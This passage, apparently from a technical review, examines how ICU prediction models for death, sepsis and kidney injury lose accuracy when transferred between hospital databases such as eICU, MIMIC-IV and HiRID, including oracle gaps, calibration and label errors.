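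The three harmonised databases largely overlapped in a t-SNE plot, yet models trained on one database still did not transfer well to another. Overlap in such a plot is therefore weak evidence that a model trained at one hospital will work at another.

### Why three databases count as "truly out-of-distribution"

Londschien and colleagues kept three databases mainly for testing: NWICU, PICdb and Zigong. They call these "truly out-of-distribution" and chose them based on who the patients were and which variables the hospitals had recorded.

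- PICdb, with 13,516 stays, comes from a children's hospital. The other databases exclude children, apart from the older part of MIMIC.
- Zigong, with 2,583 stays, includes only patients with a suspected infection. Like PICdb, it has very few readings of mean arterial pressure.
- NWICU, with 28,150 stays, has fewer measurements per patient than the others.

They argue that a developer would do the same, since someone building a model for ordinary adult ICUs would probably leave a children's hospital out of the training data. Because the reasons concern the make-up of the data and not the scores, the researchers also have less room to pick databases that suit their method.

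The label covers three different problems, though. PICdb tests a model on a kind of patient that is rare in its training data. Zigong tests it on a selected group of adults, and NWICU tests it on American adults whose records have more gaps. Separate scores are more useful than an average over the three, which would not show which problems a method handles well.

The other six databases are not six independent sites either. Two of them are the older and newer MIMIC records, so holding out one still leaves the same Boston hospital in the training data. eICU counts as one environment although it contains more than 200 hospitals. In a leave-one-database-out test, it is therefore the most varied training source, and its score hides the most variation when it is held out.

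### Harmonised collections and new databases

Researchers can hold out a database only if its records have the same variables and units as the rest. Burger and colleagues built their collection on ricu, a software package that defines clinical concepts such as heart rate and maps each database's own variables to them. The collection combines eight ICU databases with the emergency department records that accompany MIMIC-IV. It has over 600,000 stays, compared with about 400,000 in YAIB, and almost a billion data points at intervals of five minutes or an hour.

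reprodICU, from Charité, the university hospital in Berlin, combines seven databases from four countries. It has 469,822 ICU admissions by almost 350,000 patients between 2001 and 2022, and 136 variables for measurements, test results and treatments. Its developers call it the largest public harmonised ICU dataset, although Burger and colleagues report more stays when they include the emergency department. reprodICU does as little preprocessing as possible, to stay close to the original records. That leaves each research team to decide how to fill gaps, remove outliers and split the data, so scores from two teams may not be comparable. It also includes both MIMIC databases, and anyone who splits it by database has to deal with their overlap.

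Harmonisation makes the held-out database more like the training data than a new hospital's records would be. Before a model is run on the test records, people have studied them, matched their variables to the common list and converted their units. A hospital that installs a model has to do this work itself, perhaps with less time and expertise, and its mistakes would lower the model's accuracy in ways these benchmarks don't measure.

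The collections also cover a small part of the world. Burger and colleagues were the first to combine ICU data from China with American and European data. Londschien and colleagues consider three databases unusual, including both Chinese ones, so the nine databases include no ordinary adult ICU in Asia. The Korean collection that Elbers lists could help fill that gap. MIMIC-BR, from Brazil, and SafeICU, from India, would add two countries that none of these benchmarks includes.

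A new database is most useful for testing if it contains several hospitals and identifies which patients came from each. Researchers can then hold out individual hospitals as well as the whole country, and check whether a model's performance drops more in a new country than at a new hospital in the same country. A database from a single hospital doesn't allow this comparison, because the country, the software and the hospital's own practices all change at once.

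## How much accuracy does a model lose at a new hospital?

Measured losses in AUROC range from zero to about 0.25, depending on the predicted outcome, the two hospitals, and the baseline for comparison.

### Four databases, each tested on the others

The most complete results come from *The Impact of Multi-Institution Datasets on the Generalizability of Machine Learning Prediction* (Rockenschaub, Hilbert and colleagues, 2024), the published version of the ICU study described earlier. It covers 334,812 stays in AmsterdamUMCdb, HiRID (Bern), eICU and MIMIC-IV. The researchers trained models on one database at a time and tested each on all four. The models predicted death in the ICU once per stay, after the first 24 hours. For acute kidney injury and sepsis, they predicted every hour whether the condition would begin in the next six hours.

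Every model used the same 52 variables, mostly vital signs and laboratory results. The researchers left out drugs, procedures and existing illnesses. They held back a fifth of each database and tested both local and outside models on those patients.

At the training hospital, AUROCs were 0.838–0.869 for death, 0.823–0.866 for kidney injury and 0.749–0.824 for sepsis. The largest drop at another hospital was 0.200, according to the published article. The study's preprint reports results for every pair of databases and three kinds of network. The table shows the preprint's results for a temporal convolutional network, which slides small filters along the patient's hourly data. These differ somewhat from the published figures, and a few of the drops are larger than 0.200. Results for models tested on the database they were trained on are in bold.

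| Outcome | Trained on | Amsterdam | Bern | eICU | MIMIC-IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death | Amsterdam | **0.848** | 0.781 | 0.786 | 0.792 |
| Death | Bern | 0.751 | **0.839** | 0.681 | 0.710 |
| Death | eICU | 0.815 | 0.796 | **0.853** | 0.846 |
| Death | MIMIC-IV | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.828 | **0.873** |
| Kidney injury | Amsterdam | **0.887** | 0.640 | 0.657 | 0.724 |
| Kidney injury | Bern | 0.743 | **0.824** | 0.644 | 0.636 |
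| Kidney injury | eICU | 0.889 | 0.715 | **0.891** | 0.868 |
| Kidney injury | MIMIC-IV | 0.907 | 0.689 | 0.843 | **0.888** |
| Sepsis | Amsterdam | **0.780** | 0.680 | 0.582 | 0.677 |
| Sepsis | Bern | 0.689 | **0.795** | 0.625 | 0.685 |
| Sepsis | eICU | 0.709 | 0.694 | **0.753** | 0.771 |
| Sepsis | MIMIC-IV | 0.728 | 0.752 | 0.716 | **0.824** |

The average loss over the twelve transfers is 0.070 for death, 0.096 for sepsis and 0.126 for kidney injury. The Amsterdam kidney injury model has the largest single drop, from 0.887 in Amsterdam to 0.640 in Bern.

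Transfer often works better in one direction than in the other. Models trained in Bern predicted death poorly in the two American databases (0.681 and 0.710), while the American models did much better in Bern (0.796 and 0.808). A small training set could be part of the reason, since Bern has far fewer stays than eICU, but the Amsterdam database is smaller still and its model reached 0.786 and 0.792 on the American data. The choice of network also matters, as the Bern model scored 0.730 and 0.756 on the American data with a recurrent network.

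eICU and MIMIC-IV exchange models most easily. For all three outcomes, a model from one came within 0.053 of the other's own model. Both databases are American and both are large, and eICU contains many hospitals, so the table can't show which of these helped.

### Why a before-and-after comparison misleads

The sepsis model trained on eICU has a higher AUROC on MIMIC-IV (0.771) than on eICU (0.753). But a model trained on MIMIC-IV reaches 0.824 there, so the oracle gap is 0.053. If we repeatedly pick one hour shortly before sepsis and one hour without it from the MIMIC-IV data, the eICU model ranks the two wrongly in about 23 of 100 pairs, and the local model in about 18.

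Write $A_{ij}$ for the AUROC of a model trained on database i and tested on database j. The drop that a before-and-after comparison measures has two parts:

$$A_{ii} - A_{ij} = \underbrace{(A_{jj} - A_{ij})}_{\text{oracle gap}} + \underbrace{(A_{ii} - A_{jj})}_{\text{difference in home scores}}$$

For the eICU model, this is 0.053 − 0.071 = −0.018. Sepsis is easier to predict in MIMIC-IV than in eICU, at least with these variables and labels, which hides the loss.

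In the opposite direction, the comparison exaggerates the loss. The MIMIC-IV sepsis model falls from 0.824 to 0.716 on eICU, a drop of 0.108, but a model trained on eICU reaches only 0.753 there, so the oracle gap is 0.037. The oracle gaps in the two directions are similar, and the larger one is in the direction that looked like a gain. Judged by the drops alone, transfer would seem to work in one direction and fail in the other.

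The averages above are the same whether they are calculated from the drop or the oracle gap, because in a complete table such as this one each home score enters both sums three times. In a study that tests one model at one new hospital, the two measures can differ.

The local model used as the oracle can also be too weak. In Amsterdam, the model trained on MIMIC-IV predicted kidney injury better (AUROC 0.907) than the local model (0.887), probably because the local data contain too few cases to train a good model. A model trained on all four databases reached 0.905. For sepsis in Amsterdam, training on all four databases instead of only local data raised the AUROC from 0.780 to 0.811, so gaps measured against the local model are about 0.03 too small.

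### Dresden and Boston

In *Toward generalizable and interpretable machine learning models in healthcare*, Bohlen, Rosenberger and colleagues (2026) transferred models between MIMIC-IV and a dataset they call EUH ("European University Hospital"). EUH covers 25,062 patients from surgical and anaesthetic ICUs at the Carl Gustav Carus university hospital in Dresden between 2004 and 2023. They trained six kinds of model, from logistic regression to neural networks, on 28 routine measurements.

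The models predicted death in the ICU, a stay of seven days or more, and return to the ICU within 72 hours of leaving. The table lists the best local AUROC at each hospital and the loss when a model moves to a new hospital. This loss varies across the six kinds of model.

| Outcome | Best local model, Dresden | Best local model, Boston | Loss, Dresden to Boston | Loss, Boston to Dresden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
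| Death | 0.897 | 0.885 | 0.065–0.115 | 0.061–0.102 |
| Long stay | 0.737 | 0.784 | 0.008–0.089 | 0.150–0.201 |
| Readmission | 0.642 | 0.646 | 0.012–0.096 | 0.043–0.092 |

Models that predict length of stay appear to lose little accuracy when moved from Dresden to Boston and far more when moved the other way. The difference is real, but smaller than the raw losses suggest, because the study measures each loss from the model's score at the hospital where it was trained. Logistic regression had the smallest loss, 0.008, when moved from Dresden to Boston. It scored at most 0.737 in Dresden, so it scored at most 0.729 in Boston, at least 0.055 below the best model trained there. In the other direction, boosted decision trees fell by 0.201, from 0.784 to about 0.583, which is 0.154 below the best model trained in Dresden.

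Bohlen and colleagues think the two hospitals differ in how they decide when a patient leaves. They also looked for measurements whose relation to death changed between hospitals. Heart rate and blood carbon dioxide had much the same relation in both, but the oxygen concentration in the air patients breathe did not. Its average was 55% in Boston and 31% in Dresden, probably because Dresden's staff enter room air as 21% for patients who are not on a ventilator. Models trained in Dresden associated a low value with a lower risk of death, while models trained in Boston associated it with a higher risk.

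Albumin, a blood protein, is a more worrying case because its values looked alike in the two datasets. Boston's models learned that high albumin goes with survival, which agrees with the medical literature, and Dresden's learned the opposite. Albumin was missing for 73% of patients in Boston and 29% in Dresden, so the hospitals may have tested different kinds of patients. The researchers had also found that the two datasets' measurements overlapped by more than 90%, but that check could not have caught the albumin problem because it ignores outcomes.

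These reversals don't fully explain the loss of accuracy. The more flexible models lost more accuracy than the simple ones, even though all of them learned similar trends for the measurements the researchers examined.

### Two pairs of neighbouring hospitals

A model can lose a lot of accuracy even when the new hospital is in the same country. In *Data-driven prediction of continuous renal replacement therapy survival*, Zamanzadeh, Feng and colleagues (2024) studied a gentle, continuous form of dialysis for patients too ill for the ordinary kind. Their model predicts whether a patient will recover kidney function or move to ordinary dialysis, rather than die or enter a hospice. They had data from two hospital systems in Los Angeles, UCLA and Cedars-Sinai.

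A model trained at UCLA had an AUROC of 0.835 on new UCLA patients and 0.633 at Cedars-Sinai. A model trained at Cedars-Sinai also did worse at UCLA. About 52% of patients had a good outcome in both of the UCLA model's test sets, so a different base rate can't have caused its drop in AUROC.

The researchers also trained a model on data from both hospitals, and it scored 0.796 on Cedars-Sinai patients. If that is roughly the best score achievable there, 0.163 of the 0.202 drop was avoidable. The comparison is rough because this model had more training patients, used only variables that both hospitals record, and was tested on fewer patients. When the researchers tested the UCLA model at Cedars-Sinai, they had to fill in the variables that Cedars-Sinai lacked. Some of the drop may come from those gaps rather than from differences in patients or care.

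Models transferred much better between two Boston hospitals. In *Identification of Patients With Congestive Heart Failure From the Electronic Health Records*, Sumsion, Davis and colleagues (2025) used 2,800 clinical notes, half from Massachusetts General Hospital and half from Beth Israel Deaconess, the source of MIMIC. A logistic regression trained at Massachusetts General scored 0.927 at Beth Israel. One trained at Beth Israel scored 0.968 at Massachusetts General, the same as a model trained and tested on a mixture of both.

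A model for this task transfers far more easily than one that predicts who will die. Five annotators followed one written procedure to mark whether each note's author affirmed that the patient had heart failure. The model mainly counted words and phrases, and the strongest predictors were "CHF" and "congestive heart failure", which doctors write in any American hospital. On the mixed data, models that used only billing codes or only prescriptions scored about 0.64. The model therefore succeeded in large part because the notes usually contain the answer and the labels mean the same thing at both hospitals.

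### Sepsis across countries

Several studies have tested sepsis models in other countries, and the models consistently lost accuracy. *Predicting sepsis in multi-site, multi-national intensive care cohorts using deep learning* (Moor et al., 2021) reports an average AUROC of 0.847 on new patients from the training database and 0.761 on other databases. The loss of 0.086 is close to the 0.096 in the table above, although both of the table's averages are lower (0.788 and 0.692). The two studies share several databases, so their results are not independent.

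*The Impact of Evaluation Strategy on Sepsis Prediction Model Performance Metrics* (2026) applied a model trained on MIMIC-IV, unchanged, to 40,132 admissions at eight ICUs of the Charité hospital in Berlin. The AUROC fell from 0.84 to 0.67.

The same paper shows how much the scoring method affects a model's score. The AUROC of 0.67 comes from judging the model on every hour of every stay. When the researchers scored the same model at the same hospital on a single prediction per patient, made six hours before the onset of sepsis, the AUROC was 0.61. This difference of 0.06 is larger than either oracle gap for sepsis between eICU and MIMIC-IV, so different scoring rules alone can make two transfer studies disagree about a loss of this size.

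Another common rule is to use each patient's highest score. Patients with longer stays then tend to score higher, because they have more chances to reach a high score by luck. If length of stay differs between patients with and without sepsis, the AUROC partly measures length of stay.

### Which outcomes transfer best?

Accuracy losses vary widely between models, even when they predict the same outcome. In *Artificial intelligence models for predicting acute kidney injury*, Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025) reviewed 47 ICU models and found that researchers had tested only 14 on outside data. Among the results they list, one model improved slightly on outside data, from 0.940 to 0.951, while another fell from 0.787 to 0.656. The loss also depends on the new dataset, as a third model scored 0.799 on its original data, 0.763 on one outside dataset and 0.676 on another.

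These published losses may also be smaller than the true losses. The reviewers judged that 44 of the 47 studies had a high risk of bias, and researchers whose model fails at a new hospital have less reason to publish the result.

Comparing outcomes within one study removes many of these differences. *Predicting in-hospital outcomes of patients with acute kidney injury* reports results for death and dialysis over four periods. The table gives AUROCs for held-back patients from the original data and for outside patients.

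| Period | Death, internal | Death, external | Dialysis, internal | Dialysis, external |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 hours | 0.936 | 0.924 | 0.883 | 0.742 |
| 48 hours | 0.925 | 0.922 | 0.827 | 0.776 |
| 72 hours | 0.930 | 0.884 | 0.831 | 0.752 |
| 7 days | 0.870 | 0.883 | 0.773 | 0.693 |

Accuracy in predicting death fell by at most 0.047, and improved slightly at seven days. Accuracy in predicting dialysis fell by between 0.05 and 0.14. Death within a day depends mostly on the illness, while dialysis begins when a doctor orders it, and hospitals differ in how early they start it.

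Models that predict other outcomes decided by staff also transfer badly. *External evaluation of the Dynamic Criticality Index* tested models that predict whether a child in hospital will be in intensive care at several later times. Models built on data from many institutions did much worse at a single hospital. Models built the same way from that hospital's own records did very well, so the outcome was predictable there. The researchers attribute the drop to local factors such as the number of ICU beds, nursing capacity and care protocols.

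A weak model's loss should be measured as a share of its advantage over guessing, because an AUROC that starts near 0.5 has little room to fall. Bohlen and colleagues' boosted trees predicted readmission in Boston with an AUROC of only 0.646, or 0.146 better than guessing, and lost 63% of that advantage (0.092) in Dresden. The same kind of model lost 71% for a long stay and at most 26% for death. By this measure, death transfers best of the three outcomes and readmission does almost as badly as length of stay, although Bohlen and colleagues call readmission the most consistently transferable.

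The four-database results also show the smallest loss for models that predict death. On average, these models lose 20% of their lead over guessing, compared with 33% for models that predict sepsis and 34% for those that predict kidney injury.

### Why probabilities can fail when the ranking holds

All of these figures measure ranking. A model can rank patients correctly and still give the wrong probabilities, as it did at the invented hospital B. Suppose the new hospital's ICU has more nurses, and this halves every patient's odds of dying. The order of the patients by risk stays the same and the calibration slope is still 1, but the intercept is about −0.69. A patient with a predicted risk of 40% has a true risk of 25%, and a predicted 10% corresponds to a true risk of about 5%. The record doesn't include staffing, so the model can't lower its predictions. The same would happen if the hospital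 admitted patients who were healthier in some way that nobody records. If the extra nurses helped some patients much more than others, the true risks would no longer follow the order of the predictions, and the AUROC could fall too.

Some miscalibration comes from training, not the new hospital. Few hours in the data precede sepsis, so the model in the Berlin test was trained with extra weight on those hours in the loss. If the weight is w, the model learns odds that are w times too high. With a weight of 9, a patient whose true risk is 10% gets a score of 50%. The order of the scores stays the same, but they can't be read as probabilities, even at the hospital where the model was trained.

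A fair test of calibration therefore requires correcting the model first on data from where it was trained. Rockenschaub and colleagues did this with isotonic regression, which maps scores to the outcome frequencies observed among held-back patients and never reverses the order of two patients. The overestimates they then found at new hospitals are more likely to reflect the change of hospital.

The reverse failure is also possible. With good outcomes equally common at UCLA and Cedars-Sinai, a model could predict the right number of them at Cedars-Sinai and still be poor at identifying which patients would have them. A hospital that checked only the average prediction would miss this.

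### Different patients or different labels?

A model's score can fall at a new hospital because patients and care differ, or because the outcome is labelled differently in the new hospital's data. The sepsis studies cannot separate these two causes. They define sepsis as organ failure with a suspected infection, normally identified by both antibiotics and a laboratory culture. Bern, eICU and Berlin had no usable data on cultures, so the researchers relied on antibiotics alone there.

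Small changes to such a rule can change how many stays are labelled as sepsis. Moor and colleagues labelled up to 37% of Bern's stays as sepsis. Rockenschaub and colleagues found far fewer in the same database, and suspect this is because they required at least three days of antibiotics. They also dropped 80 of eICU's 208 hospitals from the sepsis task because these had no recorded cases. It is unlikely that all 80 treated no sepsis in their ICUs, so their records were probably incomplete. Some of the remaining hospitals may have the same problem to a lesser degree.

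Wrong labels lower the AUROC even of a model that works perfectly well. Suppose a share a of the patients labelled as cases are not cases, a share b of those labelled healthy are cases, and the mistakes are unrelated to the model's scores. Then

$$\text{measured AUROC} - 0.5 = (1 - a - b)\,(\text{true AUROC} - 0.5)$$

If a is 20% and b is 2%, a true AUROC of 0.824 becomes a measured 0.753. These match the home scores for sepsis in MIMIC-IV and eICU, respectively. Nobody knows the real error rates, so this shows only that fairly ordinary label errors could have caused the difference, not that they did.

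The oracle gap reduces this problem, because random mistakes in the test labels also lower the oracle's score. It does not help when the mistakes follow a pattern. For example, a hospital may give several days of antibiotics as a precaution after certain operations. The rule may count some of those patients as having sepsis, and a model trained there will learn to recognise them. An outside model will not, so the oracle gap grows, even if the outside model is better at detecting real sepsis.

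Kidney injury in Bern may be a similar case. The average oracle gap is 0.179 for transfers to or from Bern and 0.074 for the rest. The definition of kidney injury includes the rate of urine flow, which Bern's system stores directly but the researchers had to calculate for the other databases. This can't be the whole explanation, because transfers involving Bern also had a larger gap for death (0.094 against 0.045), and that label doesn't depend on urine.

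Researchers can find out by having the same people apply the same rules at both hospitals, as Sumsion and colleagues' annotators did for heart failure. For sepsis, clinicians would need to read a sample of patients' charts at each hospital. Researchers could then score the outside model and the oracle against the clinicians' judgement and see how much of the gap remained.

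## Why do some held-out hospitals show no loss?

Models usually lost accuracy when researchers moved them from one database to another. But when researchers held out hospitals or whole regions within eICU, they often found no loss. This is surprising because eICU's 208 American hospitals differ in size, patients and death rates. The hospitals may still be alike in everything that matters for the prediction. The experiments may also have been too small to detect a loss, or have tested a task that happens to transfer well.

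### The South and hospital 73

Zhang and colleagues trained models on three regions of the United States to predict death in hospital, then tested them in the South. Ordinary training (ERM) reached an AUROC of 0.879. An oracle trained on every region, including the South, reached 0.878, and one trained on the South alone reached 0.852. The oracle gap is therefore zero or slightly negative. The South-only oracle may have scored lower because it was trained on fewer patients.

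The researchers concluded that the South was probably not out of distribution, so results there are weak evidence about whether special training methods work. Forcing a model to rely only on patterns shared by all the training regions even lowered its score in the South. The same procedure did reveal a gap in chest X-rays, where ERM scored 0.718 for pneumonia on the held-out PadChest collection and the local oracle scored 0.841.

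An earlier study had suggested that eICU models transfer well. In *Generalizability of predictive models for intensive care unit patients*, Johnson, Pollard and Naumann (2018) expected a model to do considerably worse at new ICUs, and a local model to overtake it once the hospital had enough patients. They trained a logistic regression on half of the 46 eICU hospitals with at least 500 suitable stays and tested it on each of the others. The model predicted death from 82 variables, mostly vital signs and laboratory results from the first day, and used no treatment data.

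The AUROC was 0.854 in cross-validation on the training hospitals. At the new hospitals, it ranged from 0.688 to 0.933 and was on average only slightly lower. Chance explains part of this variation. At a hospital with 500 stays and 40 deaths, a model with a true AUROC of 0.854 would usually score between 0.78 and 0.93. The lowest score is probably too low to be chance, but without an oracle for that hospital we can't tell whether the model failed or the patients were hard to rank.

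The researchers trained local models at hospital 73, the largest test hospital. They set aside 500 patients for testing and added the others to the training data 200 at a time. The local model's AUROC rose from 0.614 with the first 200 patients to 0.796 with 2,400, still below the 0.849 of the model trained on other hospitals' data. The local model might have kept improving with more patients. Two other hospitals showed a similar pattern.

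### Searching for the worst hospitals

Zhang and colleagues had picked the South because its patients' demographics stood out, which is no guarantee that a model will fail there. Spathis and Hyland (2022), in *Looking for Out-of-Distribution Environments in Multi-center Critical Care Data*, let the models choose instead. They kept the same task and type of network and used the 127 eICU hospitals with at least 50 eligible patients. The search went as follows:

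1. Leave out hospital m and train a model on all the others.
2. Score it on held-back patients from the training hospitals and on held-back patients from hospital m, and calculate the drop, $\text{AUROC}_{\text{in}} - \text{AUROC}_{\text{out}}$.
3. Do this for every hospital and rank the hospitals by their drop.
4. Take the fifth of hospitals with the largest drops. Use the larger ones as the test set and the rest for tuning.
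5. Train an ERM model on the remaining hospitals, one oracle on the test hospitals alone and another on all hospitals together. Score all three on the same held-back patients from the test hospitals.
6. Repeat step 5 with about 1,500 training patients for each model, sampling within each hospital so that no hospital drops out entirely.

Without step 6, ERM has about twelve times as much data as the local oracle, and that advantage could hide a real difference between hospitals. The search produced 12 hospitals for testing and 8 for tuning.

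| Model | Training patients | AUROC (95% interval) | AUROC at equal size (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 17,962 | 0.71 (0.63–0.79) | 0.68 (0.60–0.76) |
| Oracle, all hospitals | 20,337 | 0.72 (0.64–0.79) | 0.69 (0.61–0.77) |
| Oracle, test hospitals only | 1,525 | 0.71 (0.64–0.78) | 0.67 (0.59–0.74) |

Training on local patients brought no visible benefit, even at the hospitals where models had done worst. The same was true of a much smaller network, which scored 0.73 with ERM and 0.70 as the local oracle when the training sets were the same size.

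The experiment is much too noisy to rule out a moderate gap, though. The local oracle had 1,525 training patients in both columns, yet it scored 0.71 in one and 0.67 in the other. Across different random starts of training, ERM averaged 0.62 and the local oracle averaged 0.58, with a standard deviation of 0.05 for the oracle. That much variation could easily hide an oracle gap of 0.03 or 0.04.

All three models also scored far below the 0.84 to 0.88 that models reached on patients from their training hospitals. The test hospitals might have patients whose outcomes are hard to predict, or the search could have picked hospitals whose scores were low by chance. The test hospitals had 181 patients each on average, and 70% of these went into training. If the researchers divided the rest equally between tuning and testing, a typical hospital had about 27 test patients, of whom about three died.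 With so few deaths, the AUROC has a standard error of about 0.14. If every hospital had a true AUROC of 0.86 and a test set of that size, the lowest fifth would still average roughly 0.66.

Other results in the study suggest that noise affected the ranking. Nearly all the suspect hospitals had between 100 and 400 patients, and none of the few large hospitals stood out. At some small hospitals the AUROC was near or below 0.5, while at others it was higher than at the training hospitals. Spathis and Hyland suggest comparing the ranking with a simulation in which all hospitals have the same expected score, but leave that for later work. If they used the same held-back patients for the search and the final test, as their description suggests, bad luck in the search would also have lowered all three final scores.

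Another weakness of the ranking is that it uses the drop in performance from the training hospitals instead of the oracle gap, so a hospital whose patients are hard for any model to rank will look OOD. The researchers chose the drop so that the search would not train on data from the hospital being evaluated.

Scores were lowest in the Midwest and at hospitals with no recorded region. The South was in the middle, which fits the earlier failure to find a loss there. Hospitals with older patients did slightly worse, and the balance of men and women made no visible difference. The researchers also held out groups of patients by age and sex. The local oracle had an advantage only for young women, scoring 0.82 against 0.81, a difference well within chance.

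### Transfers between single hospitals

Singh, Mhasawade and Chunara (2022), in *Generalizability challenges of mortality risk prediction models*, reached a more pessimistic conclusion from the same database. They trained a logistic regression at one hospital and tested it at another, for every pair among the ten hospitals with the most stays. The model used 14 variables from an established severity score, such as age, blood pressure and urine output, to predict death. They then grouped hospitals into four regions and repeated the test between regions.

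The table gives medians, with interquartile ranges in brackets. A negative change means the model did worse at the new site than on held-out patients from where it was trained.

| | Between hospitals | Between regions |
|---|---|---|
| Stays sampled from each | 1,631 | 5,000 |
| AUROC at the new place | 0.801 (0.777 to 0.832) | 0.804 (0.795 to 0.813) |
| Change in AUROC | −0.018 (−0.065 to 0.032) | −0.001 (−0.017 to 0.016) |
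| Calibration slope at the new place | 0.853 (0.725 to 0.983) | 0.968 (0.904 to 1.018) |
| Change in calibration slope | −0.074 (−0.279 to 0.121) | −0.008 (−0.081 to 0.075) |

The typical transfer between hospitals lowered AUROC only slightly, but a quarter of transfers lowered it by at least 0.065 and another quarter raised it by at least 0.032. Pooling hospitals by region removed most of that spread and barely changed the typical AUROC. Some of the narrowing comes from averaging, because a regional test set combines hospitals where a model performs well with hospitals where it performs badly. The regional models also had three times as much training data, which by itself would reduce overfitting and bring the calibration slope closer to 1. So we can't tell from this experiment how much the variety of hospitals contributed.

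Models from hospital 73 lost much more than was typical, with a median change of −0.087 in AUROC and −0.312 in calibration slope. At this hospital, Johnson and colleagues found that an outside model beat the local one. *The Data Addition Dilemma* (Shen, Raji and Chen, 2024) reports that only 1.9% of its patients died, compared with 5–10% at the other hospitals studied. At that rate, a model trained on 1,631 stays has about 30 deaths to learn from. Hospital 73 is a poor source of training data for this task, even though it has the most stays.

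Unlike Singh and colleagues, Shen and colleagues also compared outside models with local ones at the same hospital. They used 12 large eICU hospitals, trained every model on 1,500 patients and used test sets of 400 patients. At hospital 73, a model trained at hospital 199 beat the local model by 0.06, though the test set there would include only about eight deaths. At hospital 338, the same model was 0.04 worse than the local one. Across all pairs, outside models did worse more often than better.

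These differences appeared with more than one kind of model. The pairs that transferred badly with logistic regression tended to do so with boosted decision trees (correlation 0.76), and the results for the trees correlated more weakly with those for a recurrent network (0.47). Part of this correlation may come from chance features of the shared data. Still, single hospitals in eICU seem to differ in ways that affect a model, and holding out a whole region averages out many of these differences.

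### Racial gaps in missed deaths

Singh and colleagues also checked whether models missed deaths equally often in different racial groups. They put African American, Hispanic and Asian patients in one group and everyone else in the other. A model "missed" a death if the patient's predicted risk was below the new hospital's overall death rate. When models were moved from one hospital to another, the share of missed deaths differed between the two groups by a median of 9.3 percentage points, and by at least 16.8 points in a quarter of these transfers. For transfers between regions, the median difference was 4.0 points. The group with the higher share of missed deaths varied from transfer to transfer.

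These medians ignore the direction of the gap, so chance alone makes them larger than zero. If a test sample had 20 deaths in one group and 80 in the other, and the model truly missed a quarter of the deaths in both, the median absolute gap would still be about 7 points. Hospital 338's minority group had only 74 patients, few of whom can have died. Much of the gap between single hospitals may therefore be noise, and the larger regional samples would have shrunk it even if nothing else had changed.

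The regional gap was 6.4 points for models moved from the Midwest to the West, with a 95% interval from −7.7 to 17.4. Singh and colleagues report a p-value of 0.00001, but the test appears to treat 100 overlapping samples of the same patients as independent evidence. The study doesn't establish a consistent racial disadvantage, but the size of the racial gap did not follow the AUROC or the calibration slope, which is a good reason to check each group separately.

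### What differed between these hospitals?

Singh and colleagues compared the hospitals' data using a statistical test that compares whole distributions. Every pair of hospitals differed significantly, and so did every pair of regions. Yet models transferred from one region to another typically lost no accuracy. A significant difference between two hospitals' records is therefore poor evidence that a model will fail, particularly with large samples, where even trivial differences become significant. The size of the difference was also only weakly related to the loss of accuracy.

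The researchers then tried to trace the source of the differences with a causal discovery algorithm, which tests which variables remain associated after accounting for others and draws a graph of arrows that could explain the pattern. They included the hospital as one of the variables. In the resulting graph, all 14 inputs and the outcome depended on the hospital, but many only indirectly. Direct arrows ran from the hospital to age, race, three of six vital signs and three of six laboratory measurements. Region, number of beds and teaching status explained only part of this.

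Singh and colleagues do not list death among the variables directly affected by the hospital. If that is right, hospitals differed mainly in their patients and measurements, and patients with the same record ran similar risks. This would be covariate shift, which a good model can withstand. The missing link to death is weak evidence, though, because the algorithm can miss a real direct effect when data are limited. It also cannot distinguish whether a link between hospital and temperature reflects sicker patients or different thermometers.

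Race had direct arrows to nine inputs, four of which also varied directly with the hospital. Singh and colleagues therefore suggest that the relations between measurements and death learned in one hospital may not hold for the same racial group in another. They treat race as a stand-in for social conditions and unequal care.

Simpler comparisons of patients did no better at predicting a loss. Among the 12 hospitals that Shen and colleagues studied, differences in age, sex, race or death rate had no clear relation to the loss of accuracy, even though the share of Black patients ranged from 1% to 53%. A classifier trained to tell two hospitals' records apart was a weak predictor. The more confidently it recognised the training hospital's patients, the worse the model tended to do at the other hospital (correlation −0.30). That accounts for only about 9% of the variation, so it is little help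 in deciding whether a particular hospital is OOD.

### A large gap in the Midwest

*Discovering Hierarchy-Grounded Domains with Adaptive Granularity for Clinical Domain Generalization* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found a much larger gap in eICU after training on three regions and holding out the Midwest. In separate tasks, the models predicted readmission within a set period and the diagnoses at the next visit, not death. Their inputs were codes for past diagnoses and treatments instead of vital signs and laboratory results.

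The table gives scores, in percent, for ordinary training and for an oracle trained on data from the Midwest. Weighted F1 combines precision and recall across all diagnoses, and recall at ten is the share of a patient's actual diagnoses that appear among the model's top ten predictions.

| Task | Measure | Plain model | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readmission | AUROC | 51.3 | 69.3 |
| Readmission | AUPRC | 12.0 | 22.7 |
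| Next diagnoses | Weighted F1 | 53.9 | 63.2 |
| Next diagnoses | Recall at ten | 71.4 | 79.1 |

On readmission, the plain model lost 93% of the oracle's advantage over chance, which left it hardly better than guessing. The choice of region can't be the main reason for this loss. The Midwest had some of the lower scores in Spathis and Hyland's search, but Singh and colleagues' models for predicting death transferred among four regions, including the Midwest, with almost no loss.

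The inputs and the tasks are more likely causes. Hospitals code the same illness differently, and staff decide which treatments to record. Readmission depends on when a hospital sends patients home and where they go next, and models that predicted it also transferred badly between Dresden and Boston. But Hu and colleagues changed the inputs and the task together and report no eICU results for death, so their experiment doesn't show how much each change contributed.

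The gap also seems partly due to the set-up. On MIMIC-III, which comes from a single hospital, the same researchers trained on patients with public insurance and tested on those with private insurance. The plain model's AUROC for death was 55.0, against 70.6 for the oracle. Patients on public insurance are usually older, so some loss is plausible, but this is a very large gap for one hospital and a task on which models usually transfer well.

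The oracle may also have had an unfair advantage. Hu and colleagues write that the test set was unseen by every model except the oracle. If the oracle trained on the same patients it was tested on, it could have memorised some of their outcomes and scored higher than any model could on new patients from the Midwest. But an inflated oracle score wouldn't explain why the plain model scored close to chance. Other methods trained on the same three regions reached up to 62.1, so a good part of the gap could be closed without data from the Midwest.

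### Which explanation fits?

**The training hospitals already cover the variation.** A model trained on a hundred hospitals has probably seen patients and clinical practices like those at the next one. The results at hospital 73 fit this explanation. So does the equal-size comparison by Spathis and Hyland, in which a model trained on 1,554 patients from many hospitals did about as well as one trained on 1,525 local patients. But variety in the training data can't be the whole answer, because models trained at a single eICU hospital also typically lost only about 0.02. All the hospitals are American, belong to one remote-monitoring programme and supplied data from the same two years, so they may have been fairly similar to begin with.

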